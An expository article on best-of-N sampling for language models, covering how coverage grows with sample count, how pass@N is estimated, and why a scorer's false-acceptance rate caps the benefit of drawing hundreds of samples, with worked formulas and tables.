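# When best-of-N sampling scales to hundreds of samples: programmatic checks versus learned judges

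## Drawing many answers and letting a scorer pick one

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A user gives the model the same task N times and submits the answer that a scoring procedure selects. N can be as small as two or very large. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, drew as many as a million programs for a single contest problem. Companies also use the method in products, and *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the "high compute" mode of Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example. Whether hundreds of samples are worthwhile depends largely on the scorer, and above all on how often it accepts a wrong answer.

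### Why one prompt yields different answers

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025, *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*). With two candidate tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Each token influences all the later ones, so two runs that diverge early can end in quite different solutions.

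At zero temperature, the software always picks the most likely token. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that the model is then deterministic, once outside sources of randomness are removed, so it solves a given question either every time or never, and a second sample adds nothing. At very high temperatures, the text becomes noise. Orly and colleagues typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures, using four models on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. For nearly every question, the chance of a correct answer had a single peak, sometimes at zero temperature and sometimes above it.

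A higher temperature generally works better with more samples. Best-of-N needs only one good answer, so it can tolerate some extra bad ones, and Du and colleagues accordingly set the temperature slightly higher for best-of-N than for majority voting. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to the model-hosting service OpenRouter, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets, and a developer-forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, records an error message from a model that accepts only the default of 1. Repeated calls at that default still give different answers, but users cannot adjust how much the answers vary.

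### The procedure, and three ways to choose

Best-of-N takes four steps:

1. Write one prompt for the task.
2. Draw N answers at a positive temperature, each without sight of the others.
3. Run the scorer on every answer.
4. Submit the answer that the scorer prefers, breaking ties at random.

The fourth step hides a choice, because a scorer can express a preference in more than one way.

The scorer can accept or reject each answer separately, and the user then submits any accepted answer. The user doesn't have to fix N in advance and can instead draw answers until the scorer accepts one, a variant called rejection sampling. Dorner and colleagues note that this makes the number of samples hard to budget and the draws hard to run in parallel. If the scorer rejects all N answers, the user at least knows not to trust the batch.

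A scorer can instead give each answer a number, and the user submits the answer with the highest score. One answer is therefore always selected, even if all N are wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) call this ranking and distinguish it from accept/reject verification, though they concede that the boundary can be unclear. A user can easily turn a ranker into an accept/reject scorer by accepting every answer that scores above a threshold. Alternatively, a language model can read all the candidates together and name the best one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, to do this.

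Majority voting needs no separate scorer. The user submits the most common final answer among the N samples, which is practical when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters but much less so when they are programs, since two correct programs rarely match line for line. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) counts the vote as a kind of best-of-N score, but it behaves differently from the others as N grows. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that, with enough samples, the frequency of each answer approaches the probability the model gives it, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be wrong, whereas a scorer that never errs needs only one correct answer among the samples.

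### Checkers and learned judges

Scorers come in two kinds. The first, a checker, is a program that accepts or rejects an answer by a fixed rule. The most common example is a set of unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and accept it if every output matches the expected one. One exercise in HumanEval, a widely used set of small Python programming tasks, is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a model-written solution that also turned each number into an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The original tests accepted this incorrect solution because they contained only integers.

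A learned judge is a trained model that scores answers. One kind is the reward model, which is often trained on human preferences. A developer shows people two answers to the same prompt, records which they prefer, and trains the model to score the preferred answer higher. The model can then score answers that no person has read, but its score predicts what people would like, without running code or looking up a solution. The other kind is a general language model asked for a verdict in words or as a grade. Much of the literature uses "verifier" for both checkers and learned judges.

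Both kinds of scorer can select among answers when a model is used. They can also supply the reward during training, which is the signal that makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. A reward that comes from a checker is called a verifiable reward. Such training "replaces human preference labels with executable reward functions" (Ray, 2026, *Before the Model Learns the Bug*). Some checkers suit only one of these two uses. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution works for training and benchmarks, but it cannot help with a question whose solution nobody has. Unit tests can serve both uses if somebody can write them without first solving the task.

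The same flaws in a scorer can affect selection and training very differently. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using a checker that compares final answers with the known solutions. When Hou reversed 10% of the checker's verdicts at random, selection among 32 answers kept 57% of the improvement that the intact checker gave. Training kept 91% of its improvement in one run and 106% in another, so the noise did it no measurable harm. Hou's explanation is that training averages verdicts over groups of answers and many steps, which lets random errors cancel, while selection depends on a single choice. Systematic errors do not cancel. When Hou replaced the checker with one that looked only at the format of an answer, training kept between 16% and 30% of its improvement, because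 the model learned to produce well-formed answers, many of which were wrong.

### Counting a scorer's errors

Comparing scorers requires a few rates, which are easiest to see on a single task. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to that task, 100 of them correct, and a scorer accepts or rejects each one.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
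| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The success rate, p, is the probability that one sample solves the task, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. It describes the model and doesn't depend on the scorer. The true-acceptance rate, t, is the probability that the scorer accepts a correct answer, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-acceptance rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 90 out of 180, or 50%.

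So this scorer lets through only one wrong answer in ten, and yet half of what it accepts is wrong. Both statements describe the same table. They differ because f takes all wrong answers as its base, while precision takes all accepted ones, and wrong answers outnumber correct ones nine to one. The quantities are linked by a formula that Dorner and colleagues derive from Bayes' rule:

precision = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

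Precision depends on the success rate, so it changes from task to task even if t and f stay the same. On a harder task, only 10 of the 1,000 answers might be correct. A scorer that still accepts 90% of correct answers (t) and 10% of wrong ones (f) would then accept 9 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, and its precision would drop from 50% to about 8%.

A high true-acceptance rate does not by itself make a check useful. Hou's results let us calculate t and f for the format check. Pooled over 1,319 test questions, 18.3% of the untrained model's answers were correct, and practically all of those had the required format, so t was close to 100%. But 75.9% of all answers were well formed and wrong. Since 81.7% were wrong overall, f was about 93%. The check accepted nearly everything, and its precision of roughly 19% was barely above the model's own success rate.

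Authors use the phrase "false positive rate" for several of these quantities. Ray uses it for f, the number of accepted wrong answers divided by the number of all wrong answers. Li and colleagues use it for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is one minus precision. They picked 50 problems that their model had apparently solved, read one passing program for each, and found that 30% were wrong for HumanEval and 4% for their own data set after they had added many more tests to it. Converting this share into f requires the model's success rate. If a scorer accepts every correct answer and 4% of the answers it accepts are wrong, f is about 4% on a task that the model solves half the time, but under 0.5% on a task that it solves one time in ten.

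Two other papers depart even further from the usual meaning of "false positive". In *CP-Agent* (2026), it is a correct program that fails a faulty generated test, which most authors would call a false negative. *X-Coder* (2026) sets expected test outputs by a vote among eight candidate programs, and its 5.27% "false-positive rate" is the share of those outputs that were wrong, so it describes the tests, not the answers. Other papers avoid the phrase. *AetherCode* (2025) rates a test suite by its true positive rate, which is t, and its true negative rate, which is 1 − f. Stroebl and colleagues call the same pair completeness and soundness.

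Filling in the four cells requires a more reliable way to judge correctness than the scorer being tested. Li and colleagues read the programs themselves, and Stroebl and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests. The rates are also specific to the scorer, task and model. A test suite may catch the mistakes people make in contests but miss those a language model makes, so an f measured on one collection of wrong answers may not hold for another.

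### Generation and selection

Best-of-N succeeds when at least one of the N answers is correct and the scorer picks a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) call the first condition coverage and the second precision, though they use "precision" more loosely than the ratio above. Coverage, also known as pass@N, is the share of tasks for which the N samples include a correct answer, and it grows with N.

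Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, write the split as a formula. Let k be the number of correct answers among the N, and let A(k) be the probability that the scorer picks a correct one when there are k of them. The probability of success on the task is then

S = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ · A(k), summed over k from 0 to N,

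where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of N. Everything before A(k) is the probability of getting exactly k correct answers, and it depends only on the model and on N. The scorer enters through A(k) alone. With no correct answer in the batch A(0) is zero, however good the scorer.

The scorer in the table shows how much the two conditions can differ. With ten samples and a 10% success rate, all ten answers are wrong 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so the batch contains a correct answer 65% of the time. The scorer accepts 18% of answers, so it accepts at least one of the ten 86% of the time. Half of the answers it accepts are correct, so a user who submits an accepted answer at random succeeds about 43% of the time.

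Hou's experiment shows the same split in real data. Every method chose from the same 32 answers to each of 512 questions, so only selection varied. A randomly chosen answer was correct 20.9% of the time. The format check raised that to 21.3%, majority voting to 45.5%, the checker with a tenth of its verdicts reversed to 53.1%, and the intact checker to 77.2%, which equaled the coverage. On the remaining 23% of questions, none of the 32 answers was correct, so no scorer could have helped. On another 32%, at least one answer was correct, but majority voting chose a wrong one.

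## How the chance of having a correct answer grows with the number of samples

Coverage is the highest accuracy best-of-N can reach with any scorer. For a single task, it depends only on the per-sample success rate p and the number of samples N.

### A single task

One sample fails with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

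Suppose a model solves a task once in a hundred tries. The probability that 100 samples all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. With 300 samples the chance is 95%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Success rate | 10 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
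| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

When p is small, 1/p samples give a coverage of about 63% and 3/p samples about 95%.

Hundreds of samples make a large difference only within a fairly narrow band of difficulty. Going from 100 to 300 samples adds almost nothing at a success rate of 5%, because the first 100 nearly always include a correct answer, and only two points at 0.01%. The gain is largest at a success rate of about 0.55%, where coverage rises from 42% to 81%. At that rate, 300 samples contain fewer than two correct answers on average, and the scorer has to find them among about 298 wrong ones.

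### Estimating coverage

Researchers do not know the success rate of a real task, so they estimate coverage from samples. They could draw N answers and see whether any is correct, but that yields a single yes or no per task and varies a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used an estimator that has since become standard. They drew M answers per task, with M at least as large as N, counted the c correct ones and computed

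pass@N = 1 − C(M − c, N) / C(M, N)

The denominator is the number of ways to choose N of the M answers, and the numerator is the number of those ways that include only wrong answers. The formula gives the share of possible batches of size N that contain a correct answer, which the researchers average over tasks. Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per task. If two of the 200 are correct, pass@100 is 75%.

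Chen and colleagues show that dividing c by M and using the result as p in the coverage formula gives a biased estimate. Suppose a task has a true success rate of 1%, and M and N are both 100. In 37% of batches no answer is correct, so the estimated coverage is zero. Batches with more correct answers than expected don't offset these zeros, because coverage rises more slowly as p increases. The estimates average 47%, while the true coverage is 63%. Estimates from the unbiased formula above average exactly 63%.

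Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. It solved 28.8% of the 164 HumanEval problems when given one sample per problem, and 70.2% when given 100 samples and only one had to be correct. Its success rate varied widely between problems: 90% for a function that adds one to every number in a list, 17% for one that sums the odd numbers at even positions, and 0.5% for one that unscrambles a string whose letters have been rotated in groups of three.

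### Up to 10,000 samples per problem

In 2024, Brown and colleagues extended such curves to 10,000 samples. They used two sets of mathematics word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), competition mathematics written in the proof language Lean, programming contest problems (CodeContests), and SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must fix real issues reported on GitHub. They stopped at 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite because each attempt is a session of reading and editing files.

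Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite issues with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Some of the smallest models gained the most in relative terms. Over 10,000 samples, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But the Pythia models, which had seen little code in training, all scored zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 samples, including one 75 times larger than Pythia-160M.

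Brown and colleagues fitted many of their curves with

coverage ≈ exp(a · Nᵇ)

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. Drawing this curve through the first and last SWE-bench Lite results gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It then predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured, and about 61% for 500. A second batch of 250 attempts would thus add around five points, after the first had added 40. The fit is only approximate, and some curves, such as that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean problems, depart from it visibly.

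Brown and colleagues' 56% is the share of issues for which at least one of 250 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. A system could reach that figure if it had those tests to select with, but a deployed system would have to use whatever tests it could find or write. For 11.3% of the issues, the benchmark's tests also gave inconsistent results on the same code, so repeated attempts had extra chances to pass by luck, though leaving those issues out made little difference. On the word problems, where no such tests exist, majority voting and reward models leveled off at around 100 samples while coverage kept rising.

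### Why the average improves slowly

The fitted curve looks odd next to the formula for a single task. On one task, every additional sample multiplies the probability of total failure by 1 − p, so failure shrinks exponentially. The fitted curve falls much more slowly. It is a power law, in which the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks by a fixed factor each time N doubles. (When coverage is high, this quantity is almost the same as the share of tasks still unsolved.)

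*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law by how success rates vary across tasks. After N samples, a model has very probably solved the tasks with success rates well above 1/N. The unsolved tasks mostly have success rates below that, so the average can improve only as fast as the model solves them. If the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(β−1) near zero, the unsolved share for large N is proportional to N^(−β). The calculation replaces (1 − p)ᴺ with e^(−Np), which is accurate for small p, and averages it over that density. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies a density of this shape.

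The exponent β reflects how concentrated the tasks' success rates are near zero. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, β would be 1, and doubling N would halve the unsolved share. With a β of 0.2, a large share of tasks have success rates very close to zero, and doubling N solves only 13% of the remaining tasks.

The data fit this account. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the Pythia results on MATH problem by problem, each problem followed the exponential curve. They found the same in an experiment on jailbreaking, where researchers repeatedly try to make a model comply with a harmful request. One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, complied with every request at least once within the sampling budget, so it had no group of nearly impossible requests. As expected, its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

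The mean success rate can therefore be a very misleading guide to how much more samples will help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this with the MATH samples from Brown and colleagues, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 96%. The success rates measured for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Brown and colleagues measured a coverage of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000, so the model does eventually solve nearly all of those 44, but it can take hundreds or thousands of tries.

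Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. Iyengar looked at 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, and found 26 issues that none of them had fixed.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Training a model with verifiable rewards raises its average success rate, but researchers disagree about whether it also raises coverage at large N.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, code and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples. During one training run, single-sample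 success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 256 samples (pass@256) fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and less likely to produce some rarer ones. If training cuts a task's success rate from 1% to 0.01%, the average success rate across tasks at N = 1 barely changes, but coverage of that task at 256 samples drops from 92% to 2.5%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) formalizes this idea by assuming that a model draws from a fixed set of solution strategies and that training changes how often it uses each. The paper treats the gain at N = 1 and the loss at large N as a trade-off.

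There is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) studied 20 released models and separated the problems that only the trained model could solve from gains due to finishing within the token limit or being right more often. Newly solved problems, minus those no longer solved, added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. However, that study drew only eight samples per problem, so it provides little evidence about the rare solutions that matter at large N.

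The second half, the loss of coverage, has drawn more objections. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that pass@N gives credit for correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning, and that trained models lead at every N when the reasoning must also be correct. Lucky answers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 out of 25. They also saw the same crossover in code, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

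A more damaging objection is that the crossing curves could be sampling noise, which Chen Yang (2026) tested in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. Of nine public models at ordinary token limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for multiple comparisons. The results also depended heavily on the token limit. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them, and these count as failures. One trained model showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

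With the looser limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Chen Yang found real crossovers for two models with 1.5 billion parameters and none for two with 7 billion. The losses were small, about two points at 128 samples, and came from roughly 3% of the problems, on which the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. The effect of training was erratic. In 128 attempts at each of two problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the base model solved each problem 14 times, while the trained model solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

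Chen Yang also trained a small model in several ways and measured it directly up to 4,096 samples on 3,000 problems. All four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 samples. At 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, though the error bands still included zero. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and led by 24 problems at 4,096 samples.

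Reinforcement learning can also widen coverage. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 samples, compared with 85.7% for the starting model, and it did better at every N. This may be because the starting model was weak at this unusual task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that in standard training, a problem on which every sample fails provides no reward, so the model learns least from the problems it can't yet solve. The paper proposes training on problems in a planned order, called a curriculum, to get around this.

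Reinforcement learning does not seem to narrow coverage in every case. Some small mathematics models do lose a few points of coverage at hundreds of samples, but finding out whether a particular model does requires measuring it.

### How much additional samples help in 2026

*AuXSpec* also shows how quickly the gains from more samples can shrink. For the starting model, doubling to 64 samples added 5.8 points, doubling to 128 added 4.3, and doubling to 256 added 2.7. After reinforcement learning, the model gained only 0.3 points from the last doubling. It had already solved 88.2% of the problems with eight samples, more than the starting model solved with 256.

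Small models still gain a lot from repeated attempts. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave several models 32 attempts at tasks in a computer terminal. On one of its two benchmarks, coverage rose by 43.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, by 28.9 for Tmax-9B and by 19.2 for the much stronger GLM-5.2. Tmax-9B reached 84.0% coverage with 32 attempts, above the 72.8% that GLM-5.2 scored with one attempt.

Like older models, frontier models have success rates that vary from task to task. On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 went from 69% with one attempt to 87% with eight, and GPT-6 Astra went from 44% to 76%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for GPT-6 Astra, eight attempts would have given 99%. Claude Fable 5.1 stopped improving after the fifth attempt, at 82%.

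A newer model can answer more questions correctly in one attempt each than an older model can in many. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made 20 attempts at each of 100 questions. About 15% of its attempts were correct, and it answered 44 of the questions correctly at least once. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 correctly with a single attempt each.

These frontier results stop at 20 attempts or fewer, and extending the curves to hundreds is risky. As Chen Yang points out, n samples are too few to distinguish success rates well below 1/n. Tasks with success rates of 0.1% and 0.001% will both usually show no successes in 256 samples, but at 4,096 samples, coverage is 98% on the first and 4% on the second.

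## Why false acceptances set the useful number of samples

The user submits only one answer, so even when coverage is high, a checker that accepts wrong answers can lead them to submit one. Drawing more samples makes the checker more likely to accept at least one correct answer, but also at least one wrong one. On a single task, the result depends on the model's success rate p, the checker's true-acceptance rate t and its false-acceptance rate f.

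### The success formula

Suppose a checker accepts or rejects each of N answers. The user submits one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the checker rejects them all. A sample is correct and accepted with probability a = t·p, and wrong and accepted with probability f·(1 − p). The checker therefore accepts a sample with probability

s = t·p + f·(1 − p)

and rejects all N with probability (1 − s)ᴺ. If it accepts at least one, the submitted answer is correct with probability a/s, which is the precision. It makes no difference how many answers the checker accepts, because each accepted answer has the same chance of being correct. Multiplying the two parts gives the formula that Iyengar proves:

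S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

This is the probability that the checker accepts at least one answer, times the probability that an accepted answer is correct. Only the first probability depends on N, so as N grows, success rises towards a/s, the precision ceiling. The formula also applies when a user submits the first accepted answer and gives up after N attempts, because the first accepted answer is as likely to be correct as any other accepted answer.

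A test suite normally gives a particular wrong program the same result every time, so f is the share of the model's wrong programs for this task that pass. Drawing more samples cannot lower f, because they come from the same pool of wrong programs.

### How low the false-acceptance rate must be

The table shows the probability of success on a task the model solves once in a hundred tries, when the checker accepts every correct answer.

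| False-acceptance rate | 10 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples | 1,000 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 63% | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 61% | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 44% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

When f is 1%, the checker accepts about as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the user gets a correct answer no more than 50% of the time. When f is 10%, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 brings almost no improvement.

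Rearranging the formula for the ceiling shows how low f has to be. To reach a ceiling c, the checker needs

f/t ≤ (p / (1 − p)) · ((1 − c) / c)

For a ceiling of 90% and a small p, f must be at most about a ninth of t·p. If the checker accepts every correct answer, it can accept at most one in 36 wrong answers when the model solves the task 20% of the time, about one in 890 at 1%, and about one in 9,000 at 0.1%.

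Hundreds of samples are worth drawing only when p is low. Tasks that need 300 samples have success rates near 1/300, and at that rate a 90% ceiling requires an f below 0.037%, which means accepting fewer than one in 2,700 wrong answers. A checker that is good enough for ten samples can therefore be inadequate for hundreds. With an f of 1%, the ceiling is 96% on a task with a 20% success rate, where ten samples are usually enough, but 25% on a task with a 1/300 success rate.

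Learned judges are often far from such rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on scorer errors, lists 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for one language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. If these are f and 1 − t, the judge's ceiling is 71% on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 2.5% on one it solves once in a hundred tries. A stricter reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, had an f of 2.0% and rejected 39.2% of correct answers. Its ceilings on the same two problems would be 97% and 23%.

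### The loss is at most N times f

Iyengar also gives a bound that does not require knowing p. It compares the real checker with one that accepts the same correct answers but no wrong ones, with both run on the same batch. The results can differ only if the real checker accepts at least one wrong answer. The probability that a given sample is wrong and accepted is at most f, so the probability that this happens at least once in a batch of N is at most N·f, and false acceptances can lower the success probability by no more than that.

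For 300 samples and an f of 0.01%, the bound is 3 percentage points. The loss in the table is only 0.8 points, because a batch with an accepted wrong answer often has an accepted correct one too. At an f of 0.1%, the bound is 30 points and the loss is about 7. At 1%, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it is uninformative. As a rule of thumb, an f below 0.01/N limits the loss to one point on any task. For 300 samples, that means accepting less than one wrong answer in 30,000.

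The bound also holds for an average over many tasks if f is replaced by its average, but that average can hide large differences between tasks. When Iyengar ran the public tests of CodeContests problems on model-written programs, f was zero for most problems and high for a few. On a benchmark like this, the overall success rate can keep rising with N because of the well-tested problems, even after the badly tested ones have reached their ceilings. A success rate that is still rising at 300 samples therefore doesn't show that the checker is good enough for every task.

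### False rejections mostly cost extra samples

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, the success formula becomes 1 − (1 − t·p)ᴺ, which is the coverage of a model with success rate t·p. Rejecting half of the correct answers doubles the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of success at p = 1%, from about 300 to about 600, but the chance of success still approaches 100% as N grows.

If f is above zero, false rejections also lower the ceiling, because it depends on the ratio f/t. Halving t lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f. But f can vary far more between checkers than t. A usable checker might accept anywhere from half to all of the correct answers, a factor of two, whereas f can be 10% for one checker and 0.01% for another, a factor of 1,000.

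Making a checker stricter can therefore help even if it rejects many good answers. With p still at 1% and 300 samples, a lenient checker (t = 100%, f = 0.1%) does better than a strict one (t = 50%, f = 0.01%), 88% to 77%. With 600 samples, the strict checker does better, 93% to 91%, and its ceiling is 98%.

Iyengar found the same pattern in real attempts by a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model estimated the probability that each patch was right. With a single attempt per issue, rejecting patches rated below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to replace good patches the judge rejected. Iyengar's proposed planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

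Measures that treat the two errors as equally bad can be misleading here. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the shortfall of this kind of sampling in terms of Youden's index, which is t − f. The full expression also contains p and s, and it reduces to the formula above when the target is a correct answer every time. The index alone doesn't determine the ceiling. A checker with t = 90% and f = 0 and one with t = 100% and f = 10% both have an index of 0.9, but at p = 1% their ceilings are 100% and 9%. The worse checker even looks more efficient, because it takes an average of about 9 draws (1/s) to reach the first acceptance, compared with 111 for the better one.

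False rejections rule out success only when a checker rejects every correct answer to a task. Then t is zero and so is the chance of success, however many samples the user draws. Stroebl and colleagues say this is possible but are unsure whether it happens in practice. It very likely does with generated tests, because a single test with a wrong expected output fails every correct program, and about 5% of the expected outputs in *X-Coder* were wrong.

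### Answers that take many attempts are more often wrong

Across a set of tasks, answers that the checker accepts only after many attempts are less likely to be correct than those it accepts at once, even though the hundredth draw on any one task is no worse than the first. Easy tasks produce an accepted answer within a few draws, so later draws go mostly to hard tasks, where correct answers are rare and a larger share of the accepted ones are wrong.

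Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts on HumanEval problems. It rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect on mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, then asked human experts to judge a sample of the accepted ones. The experts found that 28% of the solutions were wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Language models given the same task found far fewer errors. Qwen2.5-72B judged only 12.6% of the solutions in the last group to be wrong.

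Rao and colleagues prove that if f is the same for every problem, the expected wrong share rises with the number of attempts. In a simpler version of their calculation, which uses the most likely value of p, the share approaches 100%. A real checker's f varies between problems, so that limit shouldn't be taken literally, but the share also rises in their data.

An older paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), covers a larger number of samples. Researchers read MATH solutions in which a 62-billion-parameter model had reached the right final answer. About 8% of its most likely solutions had faulty reasoning. The researchers estimated this rate at 30% for problems where majority voting failed and only one of 256 samples had the right final answer. With 256 samples, the model's coverage was 84.5% if only the final answer counted, and they estimated it at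 above 68% if the reasoning also had to be sound.

In both studies, many of the errors are right answers reached by bad reasoning. These errors matter if the user wants a derivation or plans to train on it, but much less if the user only needs the final answer.

### Why results with few samples don't predict results with many

Each threshold on a numerical score has its own f and t. Plotting t against f for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the strictest threshold, where f is smallest, and ends where the scorer accepts everything and both rates are 100%.

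Dorner and colleagues proved that, on a given task, the success of sampling with such a scorer depends only on p and this curve. If the user keeps raising the threshold and draws as many samples as it takes, only the start of the curve matters in the end. There are two possible outcomes:

- Some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, so the curve starts above zero. The chance of success then approaches 100%.
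- The curve starts at zero and rises with some initial slope m. The chance of success then approaches m·p / (m·p + 1 − p).

The slope m is the ratio t/f at very strict thresholds, so the limit is again the precision ceiling. For a limit of 90% at p = 1%, m has to be 891, which means a correct answer must be 891 times as likely as a wrong one to get a top score. Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-N has the same limit when the user submits the highest-scoring answer instead of setting a threshold.

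With two samples, the gain depends on how well the scorer separates right answers from wrong ones on average. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers improves accuracy over drawing one by p·(1 − p)·(2A − 1), where p is the probability that a single answer is correct. A is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Two scorers with the same area can have ROC curves that start very differently.

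Two scorers can have the same area under the ROC curve, 0.75, and perform very differently with many samples. The first gives half of the correct answers a higher score than any wrong answer gets, but cannot tell the other correct answers from the wrong ones. The second scores half of the wrong answers below every correct answer, but cannot tell the other wrong answers from the correct ones. If 1% of samples are correct, either scorer raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.5% with two samples. With 300 samples, the first succeeds 78% of the time and the second 2%. The second scorer discards obviously bad answers, which helps in a small batch, but it cannot pick out a correct answer from the many plausible wrong ones left in a large batch.

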